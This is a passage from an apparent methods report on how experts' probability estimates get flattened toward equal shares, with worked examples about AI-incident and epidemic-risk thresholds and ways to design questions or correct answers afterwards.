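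The errors from flattening and from missing pathways can cancel out. Suppose a company identifies four ways in which its AI agent could lose customer data, each with an underlying probability of 0.2% a year, or about 0.8% in total. Experts estimate the probability of each in a separate yes/no question. With α at 0.1 in the odds form, they say 0.37% for each, or about 1.5% in total. If the company has missed other pathways that together add 0.8%, the real risk is about 1.6%, and the flattened total is nearly right. Correcting for flattening without looking for the missing pathways would cut the estimate to half the real risk.

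### A limit of 1% a year

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards whenever the estimated chance of a serious incident is above 1% a year. If experts flatten their answers, they will put some events above this limit when the evidence puts them below it. The table shows the underlying probability at which the stated answer to a yes/no question reaches 1%.

| α | Linear form | Odds form |
|---|---|---|
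| 0.005 | 0.75% | 0.98% |
| 0.01 | 0.51% | 0.96% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0.91% |
| 0.05 | Every event is above the limit | 0.79% |
| 0.1 | Every event is above the limit | 0.60% |
| 0.2 | Every event is above the limit | 0.32% |
| 0.5 | Every event is above the limit | 0.01% |

In the linear form, an α above 0.02 makes the limit useless, because even the estimate for an impossible event would exceed it. In the odds form, the limit still works but is stricter than the regulator intended. With α at 0.2, it catches every event with a probability above 0.32%.

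If an event's underlying probability is below 50%, flattening on a yes/no question raises the estimate, so it can cause a false alarm but can't make a probability above the decision threshold appear below it. False alarms may be acceptable if extra safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm from a missed incident. They matter more if crossing the threshold leads to a ban.

Real estimates of epidemic risk fall on both sides of such a limit, with the median expert's baseline of 0.3% below it and the 1.5% estimate above it. If everyone flattened both answers with the same linear weight, flattening couldn't explain the crossing. At least half the experts gave a baseline of 0.3% or less, so α would be at most 0.006, and the figure underlying 1.5% would still be about 1.2%. In the odds form, an α of only 0.09 would turn an underlying 1% into 1.5%, so the crossing is less certain.

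The same study also asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI models were protected against users who try to bypass their restrictions and companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA had to screen customers and orders. Flattening could have pushed the 1.25% estimate over the limit (an α of 0.05 in the odds form would be enough). Correcting for flattening would only lower the 0.4% estimate, so it would stay below the limit.

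GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the effect of AI that enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan attacks. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which is exactly the limit. The model combines expert judgement with historical cases, so only some of its inputs could be flattened, but even a small error determines whether the estimate falls above or below the limit.

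The period in the question also matters. Suppose the underlying risk is 0.3% in each of five years, or about 1.5% over the whole period, and α is 0.05 in the linear form. An expert asked about one year says 2.8%, which is well above the limit. The same expert asked about all five years says 3.9%, or 0.8% a year, which is below the limit. The evidence is the same, but flattening adds a 2.5-point floor to either answer, and the five-year question spreads that floor over five years.

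Limits in other industries can be much stricter. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. If engineers checked this by asking experts whose answers followed the odds form with α at 0.1, an aircraft exactly at the limit would appear to have a failure rate about eight times the limit.

Five-way questions are less sensitive around 10%, as the first table shows, but a close result can still depend on the weight α. Saeri and colleagues report that five of their 24 risks stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years even with practical efforts to reduce them, with averages of 11% or 12%. In the linear form, an α of 0.1 would turn an underlying 10% into 11%, and an α of 0.2 would turn it into 12%. Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level, and warn that small changes to the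 definitions of harm could move a risk across it.

### A ranking of incident types

A company might use probabilities only to decide which incidents to work on first. Flattening doesn't change the order of the probabilities if everyone has the same α and every question lists the same number of possibilities, but it can change the order if the questions divide the possibilities differently.

In this made-up example, the company asked about two incidents in yes/no questions and about the other two as one outcome in a list of five. The weight is 0.1 throughout.

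| Incident | Underlying probability | Possibilities listed | Stated, linear | Stated, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent makes biased hiring decisions | 5% | 5 | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Agent makes an unauthorised payment | 3% | 5 | 4.7% | 3.7% |
| Agent causes a reportable data loss | 1% | 2 | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| Agent deletes the main customer database | 0.2% | 2 | 5.2% | 0.4% |

Under the linear form, the unauthorised payment drops from second place to last, behind an event one-fifteenth as likely. With these settings, an event in a five-way question can be up to 3.3 percentage points more likely than one in a yes/no question and still appear less likely. The odds form keeps the order here and would reverse only events with similar probabilities. For example, it would rank a 1% event from a yes/no question slightly above a 1.1% event from a five-way question.

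Even with identical questions, flattening can change the order if the company ranks incidents by expected loss (probability times damage). Suppose one incident has a 0.1% chance of costing $100 million and another has a 10% chance of costing $2 million. Their expected losses are $100,000 and $200,000. With α at 0.1 in the linear form, the stated probabilities become 5.1% and 14%, and the expected losses become about $5.1 million and $280,000. The company would then wrongly give priority to the first incident. In the odds form, the expected losses would be about $199,000 and $243,000, so the order would stay the same, but the two losses would be much closer together.

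Different weights can also reverse a ranking when different people assess each incident. Saeri and colleagues ranked risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, using ratings from experts who rated only the risks they knew about. The top five scores ran from 3.49 down to 3.44. Equal shares would give a score of 3, so an α of 0.1 lowers an underlying score of 3.5 by 0.05, the whole gap between first and fifth place. If the experts on one risk flattened a little more than the experts on another, the order of the top five could reflect that difference rather than severity.

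Asking a different question changed some positions far more. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth, compared with twentieth for severity. Flattening probably doesn't explain the difference, because choosing three risks doesn't require stating probabilities. The experts may have considered harms that the severity scale didn't capture, or risks outside their own field.

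## How should the questions be asked to limit flattening?

An analyst who has no measured flattening weight to base a correction on has good reason to ask the questions in a way that prevents flattening. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 AI models on questions about simulated worlds, where replaying the simulation gives the true probability. For a set of rare events with an average probability of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. If flattening on a yes/no question caused all of this error, α in the linear form would be between about 0.07 and 0.59. More capable models overestimated less, but the size of the error also depended on details of the elicitation. These results apply directly only to panels simulated by language models.

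### Defining the incident and choosing the list

O'Hagan describes a procedure called SHELF, in which a facilitator works with about four to eight experts. They must all agree on a definition before anyone gives a number. Experts who have to guess what the question means have another reason to give a noncommittal answer. For an AI incident, the definition should name the system, the smallest harm that counts, the period, and the record that will settle the answer. It also needs a rule about causes, such as whether a data loss counts if an employee approved the agent's mistaken request.

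Agreeing on a definition takes time, and a narrow one can miss the harm that matters. Staff might rightly think a reportable data loss is unlikely while expecting the agent to delete records that take weeks to restore. Adding a second question about the wider harm is better than broadening the first to cover both.

The analyst then has to choose a partition. *How Many Alternatives?* points out that people and formal methods both tend to assume one complete list of possibilities, although the list is often incomplete or open to dispute. In one exercise, O'Hagan asked participants on a training course how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. One group's lowest category, "less than 60", got 7.7% on average. The other group had two categories covering the same results, and these got 10.4% in total. The extra category raised the equal share for fewer than 60 medals from 1/8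 to 2/9, so the linear form gives an α of about 0.28, though O'Hagan warns that the sample was small.

If no list is clearly right, the analyst can give different lists to randomly chosen groups of experts. Comparing the groups shows whether the list affects the answers, but averaging them doesn't remove the bias. In the earlier example, the two-way and five-way questions gave 5.9% and 2.9%, and their average of 4.4% is still far above the 1% that the evidence supports. Splitting the panel also leaves fewer experts for each version, and a panel of nine is too small to split. The analyst could instead ask each expert both versions some weeks apart, but this works only if they have forgotten their first answer.

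### Base rates and scales

An expert with no other figure in mind may start from 50% when answering a yes/no question. A base rate (how often the event has happened in comparable cases) is usually a better starting point. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends giving experts base rates, incident reports and similar past cases before they estimate the effect of AI.

However, giving experts a base rate also gives them an anchor. Suppose that 2% of comparable agents caused a reportable loss in their first year, but the new agent has failed several safety tests and the evidence supports 10%. An expert who adjusts only halfway from the base rate to 10% will say 6%. The base rate was meant to reduce flattening, but it has led to an underestimate, which may be a more dangerous mistake than flattening.

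A clean record can mislead too. If the true rate is 7%, 40 deployments still have about a one in 18 chance of passing without a loss. Analysts should therefore give the counts behind a base rate and explain how the new case differs. If the panel is large enough, they can also withhold the base rate from a random subset of the experts to see how much it changes the answers.

The choice of scale can also distort answers. Percentages are familiar, but a form that accepts only whole numbers forces an expert who believes 0.3% to enter 0 or 1. Odds such as "1 in X" make small numbers easy to write, but example odds, like those in the public survey on human extinction, also act as anchors. An honest answer of 1 in 100 looks alarmingly high next to a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning.

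Asking for frequencies has one modest advantage over asking for probabilities. When people judge the parts of an event separately, their answers tend to add up to more than their answer for the whole, and this excess is smaller with frequencies. An analyst could ask in how many of 1,000 similar deployments the incident would happen. But the choice of 1,000 may affect which answers seem sensible, and the expert has to imagine 1,000 deployments of something that exists only once. As a check, the analyst could also ask for a percentage, allowing decimals and giving no example values, and have the expert resolve any difference between the two answers.

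### Asking for values instead of probabilities

If the question is about a quantity, such as the number of customers affected, the analyst can avoid a list of ranges by asking for quantiles instead of the probability of each range. A quantile is a value that the quantity has a given chance of falling below. For the median, that chance is 50%. Both formulas for flattening on a yes/no question leave 50% unchanged, so flattening shouldn't move the median.

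In the quartile version of SHELF, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, and then splits each half into two equally likely parts. Equal shares are the correct answer at each split, so a pull toward them does no harm. In another version, experts place counters in about ten ranges. O'Hagan expects some flattening there, and quartiles or thirds are preferred in the official guidance.

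The protection weakens for extreme quantiles. Suppose an expert looks for the value that the loss has a 5% chance of exceeding. With α at 0.1 in the odds form, they choose a value that the loss has about a 3.7% chance of exceeding on their evidence. In the linear form, no possible loss would be large enough, because the stated chance never falls below 5%.

People also struggle with such questions because they may not distinguish between high levels of confidence. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine driving a taxi to Heathrow Airport and to give an upper limit for the journey time. Their first answers averaged about 90 minutes, whether he asked for a limit they were 95% confident of or one they were "almost sure" of. An analyst who asks for a 99% limit may therefore get much the same number as one who asks for a 95% limit.

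Comparisons of probability and quantile questions don't settle which format limits flattening more. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,147 people forecast quantities such as exchange rates, either by dividing 100% among ranges or by giving five quantiles. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for ranges. Quantiles are therefore better for finding good forecasters, but this doesn't prove that they reduce flattening. Some participants gave quantiles in the wrong order, so an online form should check the order.

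Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for the opposite approach, in which people judge the probability that a quantity falls below a fixed value. That approach asks about one threshold at a time, so the result does not support giving people a list of ranges.

Two other methods avoid ready-made ranges. Eyting and Schmidt (2019) propose asking for several predictions of the same quantity at once, with payments for accuracy, so that the spread of the predictions shows the person's uncertainty. Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, tested a method based on events that people were equally willing to bet on. A preference for betting on some kinds of events over others didn't distort the answers, but the probabilities of an event's parts might not add up to the probability of the whole event.

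Quantiles are hard to use for a rare incident at one company. If the chance of a loss is 1% a year, the median number of losses is zero, and so is the 95% quantile. Asking about 1,000 similar companies gives a more useful median of around ten, but only if the losses are largely independent. If all the risk instead comes from a flaw in an AI model they share, with a 10% chance of causing 100 losses and a 90% chance of causing none, the average is still ten but the median is zero.

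### Order, training and discussion

Since Prava and colleagues found that question order and screen layout affect the size of the bias, an analyst should at least vary the order between experts. Putting each question on a separate screen makes earlier answers less visible, but it also makes contradictions more likely. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* keeps the same experts for a whole risk model because estimating one part often helps with another. One compromise is to collect the first answers on separate screens, then show each expert all their answers together and let them correct any contradictions. The analyst should keep both the original and the corrected answers.

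Training has to be more than a page of instructions. O'Hagan describes an early attempt by the European Food Safety Authority to run a survey of this kind by email. The answers showed that the experts either hadn't read the detailed instructions or hadn't understood them. At a SHELF workshop on long-term illness in Britain, by contrast, training, a practice exercise and a review of the evidence took all morning, and the experts started the estimate at 2.15 pm.

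It is less clear that training reduces flattening. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found partition dependence even among leading decision analysts. Many calibration exercises aim to correct overconfidence, and a trainee who learns only to be less extreme will give flatter answers. The exercises should therefore include rare and near-certain events, and the feedback should cover underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

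Forecasting tournaments can give forecasters feedback because they use questions that are soon resolved. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes four tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015, with questions such as who would be inaugurated as Russia's president in 2012. Serious AI incidents are too rare to provide much feedback, so the practice questions will have to come from other subjects, and skill at those may not carry over to AI incidents.

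Asking for reasons helps the analyst distinguish a 50% that rests on evidence from one that means "no idea". In a SHELF workshop, experts explain their answers using a shared file of evidence, which counters the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind first. But listing ways an incident could happen may make it seem more likely, so the form should also ask what would prevent it. Written reasons take time, so an analyst collecting 50 estimates may have to ask for them only where the answer could change a decision.

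Experts should write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise, a flat estimate from a senior colleague could anchor the other experts' estimates. Discussion afterwards lets experts share evidence that others lack, but it can also produce a false consensus. An analyst can reduce this risk by sharing the experts' reasons before their numbers and by keeping the original answers.

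These procedures rest more on experience than on trials. O'Hagan says nobody can tell which of the leading procedures is most accurate, because a proper test would need many randomly assigned experts and many questions whose answers later become known.

### Breaking a question into steps

An analyst can also replace one question about a rare event with several about the steps that lead to it. Suppose an attack needs five steps, each with a 10% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

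Suppose an incident requires five steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous ones have happened, so its true probability is 1 in 100,000. With α at 0.1 in the linear form, an expert who answers a direct yes/no question about the incident says about 5%, which is 5,000 times too high. An expert who estimates each step instead says 14% for each, and the product is about 1 in 18,600, which is about five times too high. In the odds form with the same α, the direct answer is 3.2 times too high. Estimating each step gives about 12.2% per step and a product that is 2.7 times too high.

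The table adds steps of 50% and 90%, with α still at 0.1.

| Five steps of | Chance of all five | Direct, linear | By steps, linear | Direct, odds | By steps, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.0054% | 0.0032% | 0.0027% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 58% | 47% | 58% | 52% |

Splitting a question into steps that each have a 50% chance removes the error entirely, because flattening doesn't affect estimates of 50%. If the steps each have a 90% chance, splitting increases the error, because flattening lowers every estimate and the small errors multiply. An attack that should succeed 59% of the time then seems to have about an even chance. Analysts should therefore avoid asking about steps that are almost certain. Murray and colleagues skipped steps with a baseline above 85%, which kept some of this error out of their estimates.

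Splitting a question can prevent a very large error if experts follow the linear form, but it makes little difference for rare events if they follow the odds form. Many forecasters give answers so low that the linear form would allow little flattening, so splitting may not improve their estimates much.

Splitting a question into steps can also introduce a larger error than it removes if the analyst ignores connections between the steps. Suppose an incident requires five steps, and there is a 5% chance that the company's monitoring has failed. If it has failed, each step has an 80% chance of success. Otherwise each has about a 6% chance. Each step then succeeds about 10% of the time overall, and the chance that all five succeed is 1.6%. Multiplying five answers of 10% would give 0.001%, which is about 1,600 times too small.

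To avoid this, each question should state that the previous steps have succeeded. The correct answers would then be about 10%, 36%, 72%, 79% and 80%, since each success makes it more likely that monitoring has failed. Even with α at 0.1 in the linear form, the five answers would multiply to about 2.1%, compared with 6.5% for a direct question.

Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. The number of possible connections also grows quickly, from ten pairs among five quantities to 45 among ten. Workshop participants worried that very detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy when they are based on little data.

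Asking experts for conditional probabilities doesn't remove partition dependence either. Fox and Levav found that irrelevant information, small changes in wording and the grouping of events affected people's answers to conditional probability problems.

A chain of steps also covers only the routes that the analyst has thought of. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says that a model can include a "leak" term for missing causes, but sets it to zero for simplicity. The paper advises against splitting a step when choosing its parts would add more error than having experts judge it whole, which is often the case when data exist on how the whole step turns out. It therefore makes sense to ask a separate group the direct question too. If their answer is much higher than the chain's estimate, the cause could be flattening or a route missing from the chain, and their reasons may help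 show which.

### Subtracting one answer from another

Clemen and Ulu studied a property called interior additivity, which suggests another way to choose questions. Suppose that A and B can't both happen. In a yes/no question, the linear form adds the same α/2 to every stated probability, so this part disappears when one answer is subtracted from another:

stated probability of "A or B" − stated probability of A = (1 − α) × underlying probability of B

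The result is the same whichever event the analyst uses as A. For example, suppose the evidence supports a 90% chance of no data loss this year, a 9% chance of only losses too small to report, and a 1% chance of a reportable loss. With α at 0.1, an expert asked directly about a reportable loss says 5.9%. The same expert says 14% for any loss and 13.1% for only small losses. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.9% for a reportable loss, which is much closer to the 1% that the evidence supports.

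We can find the remaining factor of 1 − α by calculating the other two probabilities by subtraction too. These are 8.1% for only small losses and 81% for no loss, so the three add up to 90%. Dividing the 0.9% by this total gives exactly 1%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* reports preliminary evidence that a method based on this property reduces partition dependence.

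Analysts therefore have reason to ask about broad, overlapping events as well as the rare one. To estimate the chance of losing between 10,000 and 100,000 records, they could ask for the chance of losing more than 10,000 and the chance of losing more than 100,000, then subtract the second from the first. The α/2 cancels only if both events are uncertain, because people give an impossible event 0%, not 5%.

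Subtraction may work even if anchoring isn't the cause of the flattening. *Surprisingly Rational* shows that random misreading of recalled cases also adds a constant to the average estimate, and that the constant cancels when estimates are added and subtracted in the right combination. The cancellation is only approximate in the odds form, but in the data-loss example the difference would be 1.1%, still better than the direct answer of 1.6%.

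In practice, small random errors can hide a small difference between two answers. If each answer has an independent error of about three percentage points, the difference has an error of about four points, several times the 0.9-point difference being measured. Rounding can also hide the difference, since an expert who rounds to the nearest 5% will report both 14% and 13.1% as 15%. The method therefore suits averages over many people better than one expert's answers. It also requires α to be the same for every question, which may not hold if an expert notices the pattern and adjusts the answers to fit it.

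### A question for lab staff

A company might ask its staff, "How likely is it that our new AI agent will cause a serious data incident?" and provide a slider from 0 to 100%. The question has no period and no definition of "serious", and the slider makes 50% an easy answer for anyone who isn't sure. A better version, with made-up figures, could read as follows:

> Our customer-service agent goes into use on 1 March 2027. A "reportable loss" is a loss or leak of customer data that the law requires us to report to a regulator and that would not have happened without an action by the agent. It counts even if an employee approved the action. The compliance team will settle the answer from its incident register on 31 May 2028.
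>
> We have used 60 earlier agents for at least a year each. One caused a reportable loss in its first year. Those agents could read customer records but could not delete or send them. The new agent can do both.
>
> 1. How could a reportable loss happen by 29 February 2028, and what is most likely to prevent one?
> 2. What is the probability of at least one reportable loss by that date? You can enter a percentage with as many decimal places as you like, or tick "I have no basis for an estimate".
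> 3. If 1,000 companies used this agent in the same way for a year, how many would have at least one reportable loss?

The base rate of 1 in 60 gives staff a better starting point than 50%, and the description of the new agent's powers gives them a reason to adjust their estimate from there. The second question includes no example percentages that could anchor answers. If someone answers 1% to the second question and two companies in 1,000 to the third, the form can show that the third answer equals 0.2% and have them choose the figure they believe.

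Staff should answer privately before any discussion. In a large company, everyone could read the full list of outcomes, and then a random half could divide 100% among the five outcomes used earlier instead of answering the second question. Staff may worry about how managers will react to a high estimate, so the company could keep a written record like SHELF's, which lists the experts who took part without linking them to their answers.

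## Can flattened answers be corrected afterwards?

An analyst who knows a judge's flattening weight can undo the flattening with a little algebra. In practice nobody knows the weight exactly, and for a rare event a small error can double the corrected probability or make it negative.

### Running the formulas backwards

Solving the linear form for the underlying probability gives

underlying probability = (stated probability − α/*n*) ÷ (1 − α)

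and solving the odds form gives

underlying odds = (stated odds ÷ ignorance-prior odds^α)^(1/(1 − α))

Suppose an expert assigns a 5% probability to a reportable data loss, one of five listed possibilities, and α is 0.1. In the linear form, the analyst subtracts 2 percentage points (0.1 times the equal share of 20%) and divides the remaining 3% by 0.9, which gives 3.3%. The odds form gives 4.2%. The table shows the corrected figure for other values of α, and for a 5% answer to a yes/no question.

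| α | Five possibilities, linear | Five possibilities, odds | Yes/no, linear | Yes/no, odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.2% | 4.6% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 3.4% | −6.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | −1.4% | 2.6% | −14.3% | 1.5% |

A negative result means that the weight is too high for this expert, that the linear form is wrong, or that random error lowered the answer. Replacing it with zero hides the problem and raises the panel's average. Suppose half of a panel answers 4% to a yes/no question and the other half 7.8%, averaging 5.9%. With α at 0.1, the linear form corrects these answers to −1.1% and 3.1%, which average 1%. Replacing the negative figures with zero raises that average to 1.6%. With the linear form, it is therefore safer to correct the panel's average than to correct each answer and replace negative results with zero.

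Corrections also magnify random error. Suppose an expert's answers to the five-way question vary between 3% and 7% from one day to the next. With α at 0.1, the linear form turns these into 1.1% and 5.6%, so the higher figure is five times the lower one instead of just over twice. The odds form magnifies the error less, giving 2.4% and 6.2%. But with α at 0.5 it squares any error in the odds, so if an expert doubled the odds by mistake, the corrected odds would be four times too high.

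An error in the weight can matter just as much. If the stated answer to a yes/no question is 5.9%, the linear form corrects it to 1% when α is 0.1, to 2.1% when α is 0.08, and to slightly below zero when α is 0.12. The odds form corrects a stated 1.6% to between 0.9% and 1.1% over the same range of α.

### Measuring the weight with two groups

The two-group test described earlier can also be used to estimate the weight α. In a made-up example, 200 experts answer a yes/no question about the incident and average 8%, while another 200 spread 100% over the five outcomes and give the incident an average of 5%. In the linear form, α is the 3-point gap between the averages divided by the 30-point gap between the equal shares (50% and 20%), or 0.1. Correcting either average with this α gives 3.3%. The correction removes only the part of the answer that depends on the list of outcomes. Caution due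 to thin evidence would be the same with either list, so it stays in the estimate.

If individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 1 to 5 points, and the interval for α is 0.03 to 0.17. The interval for the corrected probability is then about 0.8% to 5.9%, compared with 3.6% to 6.4% for the five-way group's raw average. The correction removes an estimated bias of 1.7 points but makes the interval almost twice as wide. With only 20 experts in each group, the interval for α would run from below zero to about 0.3, which is too wide to be useful.

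The two averages also don't show which formula is right. The odds form fits 8% and 5% too, with an α of 0.36 and an underlying probability of 2.1%. A third group with ten outcomes would barely help, because the linear form predicts an average of 4.0% for it and the odds form 3.8%. A yes/no question about something almost impossible would be more informative. For an event with an underlying probability of 0.01%, the linear form with α at 0.1 predicts an answer of 5%, and the odds form with α at 0.36 predicts 0.3%.

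### Measuring it with one group

Suleymanov describes a way to estimate the weight without a second group. The analyst asks a separate yes/no question about each possible outcome and doesn't tell people to make their answers total 100%. The underlying probabilities must still total 100%, so the analyst looks for the weight that makes the corrected answers total 100% too.

Suppose an expert gives the five outcomes probabilities of 59%, 27.1%, 12.2%, 5.4% and 1.6%, which total 105.3%. The odds form with an α of 0.1 corrects these to 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, which total 100%. The linear form would need an α of about 0.035 to reach the same total, but it would then give the rarest outcome a slightly negative probability, which counts against it here.

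This method can give each expert a separate weight, but it needs precise answers. If the expert had rounded to the nearest 5%, the answers would have totalled exactly 100% and the method would have found no flattening. The method also assumes the same weight for all five questions. Misreading recalled cases can also push the total above 100%, so a high total doesn't prove that the expert started from equal shares.

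### Why one weight for everyone is risky

Suleymanov's analysis of the coin-tossing experiment shows how much the weight can vary. The experimenters grouped the possible numbers of heads in ten tosses in four different ways, and 308 Berkeley students gave probabilities. The best-fitting weights were found with Suleymanov's rule, which matches the odds form on yes/no questions, using the true coin-toss probabilities as the underlying ones. The table converts these weights to α.

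| How the question divided the number of heads | Best-fitting α |
|---|---|
| Eleven separate results, from 0 to 10 | 0.18 |
| 3 or fewer, 4, 5, 6, 7 or more | −1.17 |
| 4 or fewer, 5, 6 or more | 0.95 |
| One result against all the others | 0.30 |

Fitting a single weight, α, to all four formats gave 0.31. But in the five-way format, students exaggerated the differences between outcomes instead of flattening them. The model's estimate of their answer for exactly five heads is about 31%, when the true probability is 24.6%. Correcting that answer with an α of 0.31 would raise it to 36% and nearly double the error. Suleymanov suggests that people's confidence in their judgements depends on which events they are asked to compare.

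The weight also varied between groups. It was about 0.77 for 104 customers at a Pittsburgh food court, more than twice the figure for the students.

Experts on the same panel can also differ in how much they flatten their answers, since *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* found that subject knowledge reduces the bias. For example, two experts might both give one of five outcomes 5%. The first has an α of zero and means 5%, while the second has an α of 0.2 in the linear form and evidence that supports 1.3%. Correcting both answers with an α of 0.1 gives 3.3%. The average of the two is then nearly right, but the correction has made the answer worse for the first expert, who had no bias to correct. If that expert had said 1%, the same correction would have made the answer negative.

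*Using cognitive models to combine probability estimates* uses a hierarchical model that lets calibration and expertise differ between individuals. In models of this kind, a person's weight is close to the group's when they have answered few questions and depends mostly on their own answers when they have answered many. This is more realistic than giving everyone the same weight, but it requires many questions per expert.

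An analyst who borrows a weight from an older study also risks correcting by the wrong amount. Most effects in Ding and Feldman's replication were smaller than in the original 2003 study, so an analyst using the original results would probably have overcorrected. For a long questionnaire, the analyst would also have to remove the influence of earlier answers, as Prava and colleagues do in their model.

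### Learning from questions with known answers

Recalibration doesn't require a theory of why the answers are wrong. It relies on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. Suppose a panel gave 5% to each of 200 events, and four of them happened. The analyst would then treat the panel's answers of 5% as 2%. Even with 200 questions, this correction is very uncertain, because four events are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%.

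Analysts usually fit a curve to answers of all sizes, such as

corrected log odds = shift + slope × stated log odds

A slope above 1 moves answers away from 50%, and the shift raises or lowers them all. With no shift and a slope of 1/(1 − α), this correction is the same as inverting the odds form for a yes/no question.

Inverting a formula is meant to recover the probability that the judge's evidence supports, whereas recalibration is meant to match how often events happen, so it also corrects overconfidence and mistaken beliefs. In the earlier example, the company staff's evidence supported 1%, but 5% of comparable companies had a loss. Inversion would turn the staff's stated 5.9% into 1%. Recalibration on comparable companies would turn it into 5%, which is more useful to anyone who has to act on the estimate.

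Recalibration works best when there are many similar past cases. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* tested it on 27 sets of flu forecasts covering nine seasons and 11 locations. A combination of recalibration methods made short-term forecasts more accurate for almost all the forecasters, but improved whole-season forecasts for only about three quarters of them. Serious AI incidents provide fewer past cases than flu, which produces new results every week.

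Recalibration also cannot supply knowledge that judges lack. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, people judged the probability that an image showed a certain kind of cell. The researchers adjusted each person's answers with a log-odds curve and counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. Accuracy barely changed, from 68.7% to 68.2%, although calibration changed much more.

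The seed questions also have to be similar enough to the real ones to show the direction of the experts' bias. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticises intelligence agencies for training analysts to avoid overconfidence without checking whether they were overconfident. Recent studies had found underconfidence in strategic intelligence forecasts, and such training could make it worse. A risk team could make the same mistake in the other direction if it assumed that its experts flatten their answers because most people do, and adjusted every answer away from the equal share.

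### Giving better judges more weight

Roger Cooke's classical model uses seed questions to decide how much weight to give each expert. The questions are usually about quantities. For each one, an expert gives three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 seed questions should fall in the four ranges, from lowest to highest.

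An expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert did. An expert who matches it exactly scores 1, and one with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, whose ranges are too narrow, scores about 0.006. The analyst weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how informative their ranges are, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

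With so few questions, the calibration score penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution. An expert whose ranges are so wide that the counts are 0, 10, 10 and 0 still scores about 0.24, forty times the overconfident expert's score. The information measure reduces this advantage, but usually by much less than a factor of forty.

Cooke's model changes the weight each expert gets but not the experts' answers. If every expert says 5.9% when the evidence supports 1%, the combined answer is 5.9% however the analyst weights them. The model can reduce flattening only if some experts flatten less than others and the seed questions identify them. Seed questions about quantities may not identify these experts, because flattening hardly affects a median.

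### Pushing a combined forecast away from 50%

Extremizing moves a combined forecast away from 50% after the analyst has averaged the answers. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the rule

extremized odds = (odds of the combined forecast)^*a*

where *a* above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. One of their reasons is the random error described earlier, which pulls the mean toward 50% but not the median. The other is that forecasters know they are missing information and moderate their answers to allow for it. If ten people say 60% and each has different evidence, someone who had all the evidence could be much more confident. This affects the median as well as the mean.

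Baron and colleagues don't regard this moderation as a bias, since each forecaster may be well calibrated. The average forecast is too close to 50% only because the group together knows more than any one member.

The estimates of *a* come from a tournament in which nearly 2,000 people forecast international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The table shows the values that worked best on 80 questions with two possible outcomes. The Brier score measures squared error, so lower is better.

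| Forecasters | Combined by | Best *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, by their own rating | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, by their own rating | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The mean needed more correction than the median, and people who knew less needed more than people who knew more, which fits both reasons. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose *a* and measured the improvement on the same questions. But a related one-parameter method, in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), beat several common ways of combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical events, with more than 1,300 forecasters.

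*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that the language models in its forecasting system hedged toward 50%, for example by giving 60% when about 85% would have been right. Extremizing the average of ten forecasts with *a* set to √3, or about 1.73, improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Fitting *a* on other questions from the same benchmark did about as well, at 0.1071. Fitting it on a different benchmark gave only 0.1104, so a factor fitted to one set of questions can be much less useful on another. For human superforecasters, the best factor was 1.72.

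The value of √3 comes from a theoretical paper, *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021). Neyman and Roughgarden assume that each additional expert adds less new information than the one before. They show that averaging and then extremizing by a constant factor gives a better guarantee against bad luck in what the experts know. Their method moves the average away from the prior probability, which need not be 50%.

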